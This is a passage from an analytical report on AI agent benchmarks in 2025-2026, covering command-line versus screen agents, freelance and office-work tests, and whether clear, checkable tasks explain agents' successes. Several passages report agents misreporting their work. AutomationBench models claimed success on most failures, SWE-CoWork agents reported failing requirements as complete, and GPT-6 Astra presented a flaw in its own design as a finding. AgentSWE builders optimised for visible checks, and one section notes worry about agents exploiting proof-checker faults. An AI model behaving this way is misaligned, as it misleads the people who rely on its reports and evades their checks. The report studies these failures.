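The same researchers wrote 45 kinds of task to favour commands, such as finding the three largest categories of spending this month or checking whether anyone sent a text during yesterday's meetings. CLI agents completed 60.7% to 68.9% of these tasks, and screen agents 22.2% to 33.3%. Benchmarks designed around the screen therefore miss some useful work that code does well. Every task had a known solution by command, so the result can't show how common such tasks are in ordinary phone use.

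### Agents that can use both

An agent can use both the screen and the command line in the same job. *CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 244 OSWorld tasks, first with the screen alone and then with the screen and a command line. Adding the command line raised GPT-5.5's score from 66.8% to 68.0%, a gain of three tasks. Three other models that the researchers hadn't trained, from Moonshot AI, ByteDance and an open project, gained between two and eight tasks each.

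Giving an agent both the screen and the command line can help much more when a job needs both. *CUA-Master* (2026) reports that on WeaveBench, a benchmark of long tasks designed for mixed use, one agent scored 6.6 with the screen alone, 11.5 with the command line alone and 43.9 with both. Most of OSWorld's short tasks can be done through the screen, so adding the command line helps little. But a long job may have one step that needs a script and another that needs the screen, and an agent missing either tool can't finish.

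Agents that can use either commands or the screen often choose commands. According to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, commands made up 40.7% of Alibaba's agent's actions on the revised OSWorld and 55.1% on OSWorld 2.0. The agent used at least one command in 92.0% of tasks on the revised OSWorld and 98.2% on OSWorld 2.0. OSWorld 2.0, the longer benchmark, has more work that suits scripts, like merging files and processing tables. The shares of actions probably understate how much of the work the agent did by command, because one command can replace dozens of clicks.

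Training also affects whether an agent uses commands or the screen. In *HybridCUA* (2026), an agent rewarded for using the command line where appropriate used commands for 64.0% of its actions, compared with 58.9% without that reward. Accuracy was only slightly lower without it. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) finds no clear link between the share of commands and success on scientific software, after accounting for differences between models and between tasks.

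After reinforcement learning, Alibaba's agent changed something by command and then inspected the result on the screen in 52.4% of its runs, up from 40.2%. On a bookkeeping task before the training, it relied on text extracted from receipts and recorded a payment as income. Afterwards, it opened the picture of the receipt, saw that the payment was an expense, and checked the finished spreadsheet.

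In another task, the agent needed both code and the screen to score 100 points in a browser game where a dinosaur jumps over obstacles. The game moved too fast for the model to choose each jump, so the agent wrote a program that detected dark obstacles on the screen and pressed the key to jump. The program failed when the game switched to night and the colours reversed. The agent noticed the change in the screenshots, rewrote the program and reached 156 points.

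### Work that code can't reach

Gu and colleagues looked for a way to do every task on the two phone benchmarks with commands. They found one for 103 of 116 tasks on AndroidWorld and 101 of 117 on MobileWorld. Most of the remaining tasks involved pictures or sound, such as copying details from a photographed receipt, drawing freehand or recording audio. A few needed information that an app displayed but didn't make available to other programs, such as the total in a shopping cart.

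Closed applications and websites are a similar obstacle on desktop computers. In Zhou and colleagues' study, Codex completed 35.3% of web tasks, and the repaired commands didn't help. GPT-5.4 completed 88.2% through the screen. Judging from these percentages, there were apparently only 17 web tasks, but GPT-5.4 still completed about nine more than Codex. A coding agent does better on a website that offers a programming interface, and the site's owner decides whether to provide one.

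Visual judgement is harder to replace. A script can confirm that a diagram contains two boxes and an arrow, but Wei and colleagues found it hard to check with code whether the arrow visibly connects the right boxes. They left 17 tasks out of their benchmark because code couldn't fully verify the results.

Leaving out tasks that can't be checked automatically makes code look more widely useful than it is. *CLI-Anything* (2026) argues that if code can check a piece of work, code can often produce it. If so, a benchmark with automatic checks will contain an unusually large share of tasks that a coding agent can do. The OSWorld figure of about 70% is therefore probably too high for computer use in general, even for short jobs.

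### General ability or a wider reach?

An agent that fills in a spreadsheet by script is better described as applying its coding skill to another kind of task than as showing general ability. If the agent has improved only in this way, it should lose most of the benefit when it has to use the screen.

Shi and colleagues' results allow a test of this. They trained a model with 9 billion parameters on 4,923 recordings of successful mixed use, then tested it with and without the command line:

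| Tools available | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 21.7% | 23.4% |
| Screen and command line | 24.6% | 40.2% |

Almost all of the gain disappeared when the model could no longer use commands. Much of it also depended on practice with the same applications, since a version trained only on eight applications outside OSWorld gained about 3 points instead of 16. This small model had mostly learned to use particular programs by command, and a little of its skill carried over to others.

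GPT-5.5, by contrast, did nearly as well on the same tasks without the command line, so it can't have depended on commands for most of its success. This could reflect a more general ability or separate training on screens and code, but we can't tell which from the scores.

*HybridCUA* offers a little evidence about training. A model trained to imitate only command-line examples completed 31.7% of tasks, compared with 43.2% for one trained on only screen examples and 46.0% for one trained on a mixture. Command-line examples were a poor substitute for screen examples, though without the starting model's score we can't tell whether training on them helped at all.

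Whether agents use the command line or the screen, they often depart from their instructions in the runs that fail, a weakness that better training might fix. Gu and colleagues found that, on AndroidWorld tasks that commands could solve, agents had departed from the instructions in 87% of failed command-line runs and 73% of failed screen runs. Writing better scripts wouldn't solve that problem, but if coding practice taught a model to follow its instructions, the model should improve with both methods, including on tasks that can't be scripted.

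## How well do agents do office and professional work?

In November 2026, the best agent completed 41% of a set of real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who had done them, up from 2.5% for the best agent in October 2025. Few of the projects were conventional programming jobs. Coding scores rose over the same period, but developers were also training their models on office work, so the fact that both rose is weak evidence that coding gains transferred.

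Researchers have tested agents on office and professional work much less than on coding. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compares the number of benchmark tasks in each occupational group with the number of people employed in that group. The tasks are overwhelmingly in computing and mathematics, and most involve programming.

Existing tests measure success in different ways. Suppose an agent writes ten reports, each with one wrong figure. The reports might meet 95% of a manager's criteria, and readers might prefer them to a hurried colleague's half the time, but a strict client would accept none of them.

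### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. To build it, the researchers recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work. The benchmark has 240 projects, each with a client's brief, the files needed for the job, and the result a professional produced. The work includes architecture, product design, 3D modelling, animation, audio production, game development and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

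Some of the projects involve code, such as building a small web game or an interactive chart. But the researchers left out back-end programming, which users never see, because their reviewers couldn't easily judge it on a web page. They also left out jobs that require teamwork or talking with a client.

Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The automation rate is the share of projects where the majority judges the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a list of criteria for each project, but found that work could satisfy the list and still fall below professional standards, especially in design.

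The reviewers agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two people who each rejected 97% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents' work becomes more complex.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects, worth about 1.2% of the total value. Reviewers found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' results and missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%. One common fault was videos that were too short, such as one that ran for eight seconds instead of the eight minutes the client had asked for. Agents succeeded mostly at audio editing, logos and advertisements, written reports, and code for interactive charts.

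By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5's score was first published as 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects.

In Anthropic's November results, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, compared with 21.3% for Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. On the full set of 240 projects, Fable 5.2's score would correspond to 99 projects and Fable 5.1's to 43.

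### Better models and better harnesses

The agents tested in July had much more help than the earlier ones. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the original budget was $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety raised it to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. It also replaced the original harnesses with Claude Code and Codex and added a tool for controlling the screen. Each agent could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics chip when a job needed one.

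The new harness also included a second, critic agent that opened the finished files, compared them with the brief as a demanding client would, and sent the work back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found this especially useful because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore came from the harness, but nobody has measured how much. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is better evidence of a difference between models, since both ran in Claude Code, though with different budgets.

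Results also depend on who does the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models. The judge accepted 17.9% of projects by GPT-5.5, a newer model, while people accepted 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge would have to open the 3D model in the right program to notice.

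Anthropic's table of November results doesn't list the harness, budget or graders. If these were the same for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the model itself improved a great deal between the two releases. Better vision may be one reason, since many earlier failures came from agents that couldn't check pictures, animations or 3D models. Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% on a test of reading charts, up from 44.8% for Fable 5.1. But GPT-6 Astra scored 71.0% on the same test and completed only half as many freelance projects as Fable 5.2, so better vision can't be the whole explanation.

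The models tested in July succeeded as often, or slightly more often, on projects that take professionals longer. Mertens and colleagues found a similar pattern for written answers to workplace tasks, but here the agents had to produce the whole project. Agents still could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would have taken a person hours.

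### Two-thirds of the criteria

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work. Its first attempt, in early 2026, used three tasks chosen to be difficult, and the agents failed all of them. By October it had a larger test, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

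In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with work that met an average of 65% of the rubric criteria. Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

A simple model shows how a high share of criteria can go with a low share of finished jobs. Suppose a job has $n$ criteria, and the agent meets each one independently with probability $q$. The chance that it meets all of them is

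$$P(\text{finished}) = q^n$$

Suppose a job is finished only if it meets ten independent criteria. An agent with a 65% chance of meeting each one finishes about 1% of its jobs. At 69% it finishes about 2%, and at 92% it finishes 43%. Real criteria aren't independent, and some matter more than others. Still, an acceptance rate can rise as steeply as it did on the Remote Labor Index when the quality of the work has improved much less.

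The models did best on clearly defined parts of the work, such as coding and data analysis. They did worse when they had to use judgement or infer a style from examples. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's charts but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then reported these empty runs as an important finding about the models' abilities. The code had run, so GPT-6 Astra got no error message to alert it to the bad design.

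The 65% average may understate how much of Epoch AI's work agents can do. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. A test that drops tasks once models master them will always make models look some way from success. In November, Epoch AI tested six models again, including two new leaders. None met its standard for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

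### When experts choose the better work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, gave a much more favourable picture of agents. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy and are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one. A 50% win rate for the model would mean that the experts had no overall preference.

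Patwardhan and colleagues found that the best models on GDPval were approaching the professionals in quality. In the same month, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index succeeded on one project in forty. The two tests use different tasks, which probably explains much of the gap. Mazeika and colleagues point out that GDPval concentrates on kinds of work that many professions share, such as writing and web research, while Remote Labor Index projects require a complete result. The grading also differs, since experts grading GDPval can prefer a model's report to a professional's even if they would want changes to both.

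Performance on GDPval more than doubled from GPT-4o (spring 2024) to GPT-5 (summer 2025). OpenAI's launch report described the gains as accelerating, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), while the GDPval paper called them roughly linear.

A newer result comes from GDPval-AA, a version run by Artificial Analysis. Tech Jack Solutions lists a score of 1,932 for Claude Fable 5. This is an Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess, which gives the chance that graders will prefer the work of model $A$ to that of model $B$:

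$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. Converting 1,932 into a win rate against professionals would require a rating for them on the same scale.

Graders' preferences and rubric criteria can also rank the same models differently. AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work in Anthropic's table, reports both. Fable 5.1 met 61.5% of the criteria and Opus 5.5 met 61.2%, practically a tie. But their Elo ratings, which are based on preferences, were 1,669 and 1,800, so graders would be expected to prefer Opus 5.5's work about 68% of the time. Graders may be responding to clarity or presentation that the rubric doesn't cover, or to something superficial.

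### Tasks from 55 fields

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of occupations than GDPval or the Remote Labor Index. The researchers worked with more than 250 experts to collect 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, which are based on the US government's classification of occupations. By their count, GDPval covers 16 of those fields and the Remote Labor Index 14. The experts submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks.

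Programs do most of the grading, but a minority of tasks, such as those that produce video, use an AI judge that answers narrow yes-or-no questions. Many tasks have a condition that the work must meet before any other quality counts. For example, an agent that writes instructions for a cutting machine scores 0 if the tool would collide with anything, however accurate the finished part would be.

The researchers sorted the public tasks into three tiers of difficulty. "Near-Term" tasks are ones that agents could already partly complete, "Full-Spectrum" includes at least one task from every field, and "Last-Exam" contains the hardest tasks. The table gives the share of tasks passed in full, followed by the average score with partial credit:

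| Agent | Near-Term | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam | All tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 38.1%, 64.7% | 22.7%, 36.0% | 0%, 11.2% | 24.0% |
| Claude Code with Fable 5 | 34.3%, 63.4% | 20.9%, 34.1% | 0%, 5.2% | 22.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 26.9%, 60.2% | 10.9%, 27.5% | 0%, 5.2% | 15.8% |

The zeros in the hardest tier partly result from how the researchers chose it. The Full-Spectrum results are more informative about professional work in general because they cover every field.

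Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, the test of command-line work. It passed 23.3% of the 105 tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* that an agent could attempt without a screen, about the same as its pass rate on the whole set, so difficulty with graphical interfaces can't explain most of its failures. But these tasks are longer and harder than those on Terminal-Bench, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure how much worse the agent is at other professions than at computing.

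Sun and colleagues also studied the failures of Claude Code with Opus 4.7. In roughly three-quarters of them, the agent misunderstood the task or took the wrong approach. The agent could use its programming skill to attempt work in almost any field, but it often lacked the specialised knowledge of an engineer or an animator, for example, and wrote its own script when an expert would have used software made for the job.

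Average scores were 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, 50% to 55% in business and law, and below 25% in education. Sun and colleagues suggest that models get far more practice with tools in areas close to coding. That would explain the mathematics score, but it would explain the agriculture score only if the tasks there are mostly data analysis.

In September, OpenAI published newer results of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.7% for Fable 5. These are not directly comparable with the earlier results. Fable 5 had passed 22.0% of tasks in June, and its average score across the three tiers was about 40%, so OpenAI must have used different tasks, settings or scoring. In OpenAI's results, GPT-6 Astra scored about 6 points higher than its predecessor.

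### A coding agent runs a company's orders

Ivanov and colleagues directly tested whether a coding agent could run business processes, using the fictional company in Odoo described earlier. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 20 scenarios of increasing difficulty. A program then checked the company's database to see whether the agent had met every constraint, found the cheapest solution, linked related records correctly, and followed company policy.

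The agent did well when it only had to enter an order for one or two customers, pick the cheapest vendor or issue an invoice. In medium and some hard scenarios, it usually found a workable plan but missed a cheaper one. In the hardest scenarios, which involved at least five decisions and five constraints, it stopped meeting the constraints and kept poorer records of its decisions. People would also have struggled with many of these without a computer.

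Some failures had little to do with programming. When told to scrap circuit boards damaged by condensation, the agent decided that they must be in a fridge. It searched the database for a fridge, found none, and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away, but they were in the warehouse with all the others. In another case, the agent ignored a rule that an employee's days off had to be consecutive. It also looked up the required profit margins and delivery times correctly, then left them out of its plans.

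GPT-5's business plans were as good as Claude's or better, but it made more mistakes when entering them into Odoo, which lowered its scores. Planning and coding were therefore at least partly separate skills in these models. Better coding would have helped GPT-5 more than Claude, whose worst mistakes came from misunderstanding the business.

The study shows what coding agents could do in 2025, but not where their ability came from. Ivanov and colleagues didn't compare versions of a model with and without training on code, or give the same model ready-made business tools instead of a command line.

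Agents have since improved at similar work. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests whether agents can complete business processes across several applications, and gives credit for a task only if every check passes. Fable 5 completed 17.4% of the tasks, and Fable 5.2 completed 51.4%. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes the same overconfidence that Ivanov and colleagues saw. In an analysis of earlier models, a Claude Opus model reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and a Gemini model in 91%.

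### Coding and office scores side by side

Several models have scores for both coding and professional work from about the same time. The mid-2026 coding scores come from Anthropic's tests, as listed by Tech Jack Solutions, and the November scores come from Anthropic's table:

| Model | Period | Coding test | Coding score | AutomationBench | Freelance projects accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
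| GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | SWE-Bench Pro | 58.6% | Not given | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | SWE-Bench Pro | 69.2% | Not given | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | SWE-Bench Pro | 80.3% | Not given | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November | FrontierCode 2.0 | 32.4% | 31.4% | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November | FrontierCode 2.0 | 42.8% | 41.4% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November | FrontierCode 2.0 | 45.5% | 42.5% | 21.3% |
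| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | 51.4% | 41.3% |

Coding and freelance scores can't be compared directly. Fable 5 scored 64.5 points higher on coding than on freelance work, while Fable 5.1 scored 14.5 points higher. The gap shrank because the November comparison used a harder coding test, not because freelance work had caught up with coding.

Within each period, the models with higher coding scores also had more freelance projects accepted, but a larger lead in coding didn't mean a larger lead in freelance work. Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.1 by 13 points at coding and by 3 on freelance work, while Fable 5.2 beat Opus 5.5 by less than 4 points at coding and by 20 on freelance work.

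Other tests of professional work don't even rank models in the same order as software benchmarks do. Fable 5 was nearly 22 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro but slightly behind it on *Agents' Last Exam*. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Epoch AI's software index put Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra, 167 to 164. The two were roughly tied on Epoch AI's own work.

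Odds, the ratio of successes to failures, give a fairer comparison of success rates than percentage points, because a five-point gain is a bigger change near 0% than near 50%. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the odds of success roughly doubled on FrontierCode 2.0 and rose by a factor of 2.3 on AutomationBench and 3.2 on freelance projects. Between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, they rose by a factor of 1.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and 2.1 on freelance projects. By this measure, professional work improved at least as fast as coding. But some benchmarks respond more sharply than others to the same improvement in a model, so these figures don't prove that professional work improved faster.

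Progress also varied a great deal from one release to the next. Fable 5.1 completed only about five more freelance projects than Fable 5, a difference that could be due to chance. In OpenAI's September results, Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% on AutomationBench, up from 17.4% for Fable 5. On coding tests, it gained 11 points in terminal work but lost 2.5 points on DeepSWE, the benchmark of large software changes. A developer can evidently make a model much better at business processes without improving it at every kind of coding.

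None of these comparisons can show that coding practice caused the gains in professional work. Training on office tasks, better vision and harnesses with built-in critics could all have contributed.

Coding may have contributed more directly to the freelance results. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for designing objects and says it can make animations and educational videos with sound by writing code. The Remote Labor Index includes many projects like these. Researchers could test how much of this work depends on code by giving Fable 5.2 the same projects and applications but no command line.

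## Is the dividing line software, or tasks that are clear and checkable?

Whether a task is clear and checkable explains agents' successes better than whether it is software, but neither explains them fully. In 2026, AI proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics and still failed most software jobs that involved asking colleagues what to build. It also improved quickly at work that only people can judge, while progress showed no sign of speeding up on some problems that a program can score in seconds.

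A task is clear if its instructions settle what counts as finished, and checkable if a program can tell whether the result is right. With these definitions, work falls into four groups:

| | Clear and checkable | Vague or hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Fixing a described bug so that the tests pass | Finding out what colleagues need, then building it |
| Other work | Proving a stated theorem | Designing an advertisement for a client |

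If subject matter sets the limit, agents should do about equally well on clear, checkable software tasks and on vague ones. If clarity and checkability set it, agents' results on bug fixing should resemble their results on theorem proving, and they should do much worse on vague software tasks. The two properties don't always go together, since a grader can have hidden tests for a task whose instructions are vague.

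### METR's messiness ratings

METR made an early attempt to separate these properties in its 2025 study of the length of tasks agents could complete. It scored all but the shortest tasks for messiness, giving one point for each of 16 features that are common in real work and rare in benchmarks. For example, a task got a point if its environment changed while the agent worked, if a mistake could be permanent, or if the agent had to seek out information. Since METR's tasks are mostly software, the scores mainly distinguish tidy software tasks from messier ones.

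Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidy tasks of similar length. When METR split the tasks into a messier and a tidier group, success rates were lower in the messier group but rose at a similar pace over time. Messiness therefore seemed to affect how good agents were more than how fast they improved. But no task scored above 8 for messiness, so the results provide little evidence about work as messy as running a department.

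### Vague requests

More recent experiments vary the request and keep the task the same. Sunjae Lee's *RealSWE* (2026) started from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of simple bug fixes in well-known programs, according to Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025). Its descriptions are also unusually good. Lee found that 88% of real requests to coding agents stated the problem with little or no further context, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems.

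Lee then wrote several versions of each of 381 tasks, without changing the correct solution. Realistic requests lowered the success rate of seven models by an average of 6.4 points. Success depended partly on whether the request described the desired behaviour and the reason for wanting it. Steps for reproducing the bug didn't help measurably, and a casual tone had only small effects.

A loss of 6 points is modest, but in a short bug fix an agent can often work out the missing details from the code. It can't do that when only another person knows them.

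### A company with 26 colleagues

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tested agents in a simulated engineering company, where each of 26 colleagues has particular duties and limited knowledge. Each of the 101 assignments involves a different real program. The agent starts with a handoff note of about 200 words, and the requirements for a typical assignment are spread among six colleagues, according to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026). The agent has to question them, resolve contradictions, change the program and report what it has done. Hidden tests then check the work.

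GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 63% of the tests of new behaviour but completed only eight and seven assignments, respectively. The other models completed between 0% and 1% of them, according to a Russian news report, Lordwind's *В бенчмарке SWE-CoWork агенты не смогли выполнить и 8% реальных задач* (2026).

Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague promised to answer later, agents often failed to ask again. Of the requirements that agents reported as complete, 31% failed their tests.

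The most informative result comes from giving the agent every requirement at the start. This raised GPT-6 Astra's share of tests passed by about 16 points but didn't raise its share of completed assignments. That is surprising. If requirements were independent, as in the earlier calculation about finished jobs, passing 63% of them and completing 8% of assignments would fit about 5.5 requirements per assignment, since $0.63^{5.5} \approx 0.08$. A pass rate of 79% should then have produced

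$$0.79^{5.5} \approx 0.27$$

or about 27 completed assignments instead of eight. Clear instructions evidently helped with many requirements, but almost every assignment still contained something the agent couldn't do or didn't check. Vagueness alone therefore can't explain the low completion rate.

### Checks the agent can't see

The hidden tests in SWE-CoWork make the work easy to grade but don't help the agent while it works. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. In that study, coding agents built other agents from a written requirement, for jobs such as translating scientific documents. The coding agents could try their work on two sample cases. Graders then ran the finished agents on six hidden cases, some of which covered parts of the requirement that the samples left out.

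When builders started from scratch, the products that scored 90 or more out of 100 on the sample cases averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. The requirement covered both sets of cases, so the builders mostly satisfied the checks they had and neglected the rest. This is good evidence that the dividing line is checkability, although the models were a few months older than those in SWE-CoWork.

Some software work is hard to check, even for the grader. In *sudo L7* (2026), Heiner, Niebres and colleagues at Surge AI collected 60 tasks from experienced engineers, with requests such as "Make this faster". A change to a customer database might work perfectly but also permanently delete records. A model grades each attempt against an expert's rubric, and the attempt fails if it misses any of the most serious criteria. More than half of those criteria concern something other than whether the code works,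 such as whether the agent mentioned a risk or reported its checks honestly.

Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts, up from 32.2% for Fable 5.1. The pass rate means little by itself, because the engineers built each task around a mistake that a leading model had made. The 20-point gain from one release is more informative. Agents can evidently improve fast at software work that can't be checked with tests.

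Agents' success rates on software tasks range from more than 80% on well-described bugs to less than 8% in a simulated company. Knowing only that a job involves software therefore gives a manager little basis for predicting whether an agent will finish it.

### Research work inside OpenAI

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI published estimates for its own researchers' use of coding agents. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without human help at an estimated 79% of tasks that required monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that required writing code to run finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

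Checkability doesn't obviously explain that range. An engineer can test whether the code for running a model gives the right output and measure its speed, while someone watching a training run has to judge whether an odd reading matters. These two figures aren't adjusted for task length, so the coding tasks may have been longer or harder.

OpenAI also estimated success by how long a task would take a person:

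| Time the task takes a person | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If every task took the geometric midpoint of its time band, about 2.8 or 5.7 hours, METR's formula would give a rough time horizon of 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling every five months. METR's own software horizons were about 12 hours in March and a working week by November, so the horizon inside OpenAI was roughly 15 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. METR's messiness ratings had shown the same pattern in 2025.

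The comparison is loose because it involves different models and standards of success. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If they assigned harder tasks as agents improved, these estimates understate the rate of progress.

### Theorems

Mathematics is the clearest example of checkable work outside software. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes AI's rapid progress there. In May, an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known conjecture about distances between points. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven with a million-dollar prize, and in October it released hundreds of results at once. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. This conjecture about the distribution of prime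 numbers had been open since 1859. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that AI might help prove it by about 2050.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They easily confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, because experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. They also confirmed that the code compiled, proved exactly this statement, and passed several independent proof checkers.

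Using several checkers protects against faults in any one of them. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had helped people find several such faults in 2026, and that some worried an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. One of the checkers used on the Riemann proof was Breitner's own, which comes with a formal proof that it works correctly.

Few software tasks have checks this good. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), OpenAI reports that it audited SWE-Bench Pro and judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken. Proving a stated theorem is at least as clear and checkable a task as a typical bug fix, and agents have become very good at both.

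However, this success doesn't show that AI can do every part of mathematics. Alpöge guided Claude over months, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), though most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, and no program can check whether an explanation gives them that understanding. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press that he didn't yet understand the proof (Golden, 2026, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*).

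### Is a formal proof just a program?

Formal proof is a weaker test of the checkability reading than it first appears, because a Lean proof is code. An agent writing one edits files, compiles them, reads the error messages and tries again, much as it does when fixing a bug. Large proofs also create ordinary engineering problems. Another Lean project, which verified the Riemann hypothesis only within a limited range, took 66 million lines of code and 240,000 hours of processor time. theHigherGeometer (2026), a commenter on a mathematics forum, found it impressive "as a feat of engineering". Training on software could plausibly help an agent manage a project like that.

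The specialty reading therefore predicts success at formal proof too, but that success is hard to reconcile with how little Lean code people have written. Williams thinks Alpöge's proof is probably longer than all of it combined. Programmers have published vastly more Python, so an agent that mainly imitated existing code should be much weaker in Lean. The automatic check seems to matter more here than the amount of existing code. Still, an agent can draw ideas from the huge amount of mathematics published in ordinary language.

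Other mathematical results depend less on programming. In 2026, Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, the claim that a certain kind of function built from polynomials can always be reversed. A mathematician can check a counterexample by calculating one determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. Claude may have used code in the search, but the answer doesn't include a large program. Results like this are better evidence that checkability matters outside software, and it would help to know how many of the year's discoveries were of this kind.

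### Good checks and slow progress

Checkable tasks are also the ones that researchers turn into benchmarks and developers use for training. Agents might be good at them because of the money spent on them, in which case checkability would matter mainly because it attracts investment. Comparing checkable problems where progress differed helps a little in testing this explanation.

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares the pace of public discoveries before and after January 2026. People reported 39 security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, by early August, compared with six in all of 2025. But METR found no clear acceleration in seven long-running attempts to improve algorithms. These included contests to train small AI models as fast as possible and the steady improvement of a chess program.

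Both activities take place largely in code and have results that are easy to check, so neither the subject nor the ease of checking can explain why one sped up and the other did not. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on finding security flaws, that some problems may suit language models better, or that AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. Difficulty probably matters too, because a large program may contain hundreds of undiscovered flaws, while each new record in a contest makes the next one harder.

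The experiment on building agents also suggests that a clear target and an automatic score, which make practice possible, don't make a problem easy. In five of its tasks, the builder had to raise a working agent's score on an existing benchmark. No builder closed more than 5% of the remaining gap to a perfect score on average, and only 13 of 25 runs improved on the agent they started with.

### Fast progress without automatic checks

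Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the odds of success rose by a factor of 3.2 on freelance projects, which people judge. They rose less on AutomationBench, which has automatic checks, on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, and on sudo L7, where the factor was 2.3. This suggests that rapid improvement is not strictly limited to work that can be checked automatically.

This comparison covers only one pair of models from one developer, and the tests differ in sensitivity. Neither coding test relies purely on automatic checks, since FrontierCode's criteria also cover style and code quality. But if gains were strictly limited to tasks that can be checked automatically, the gain on freelance projects should have been much smaller.

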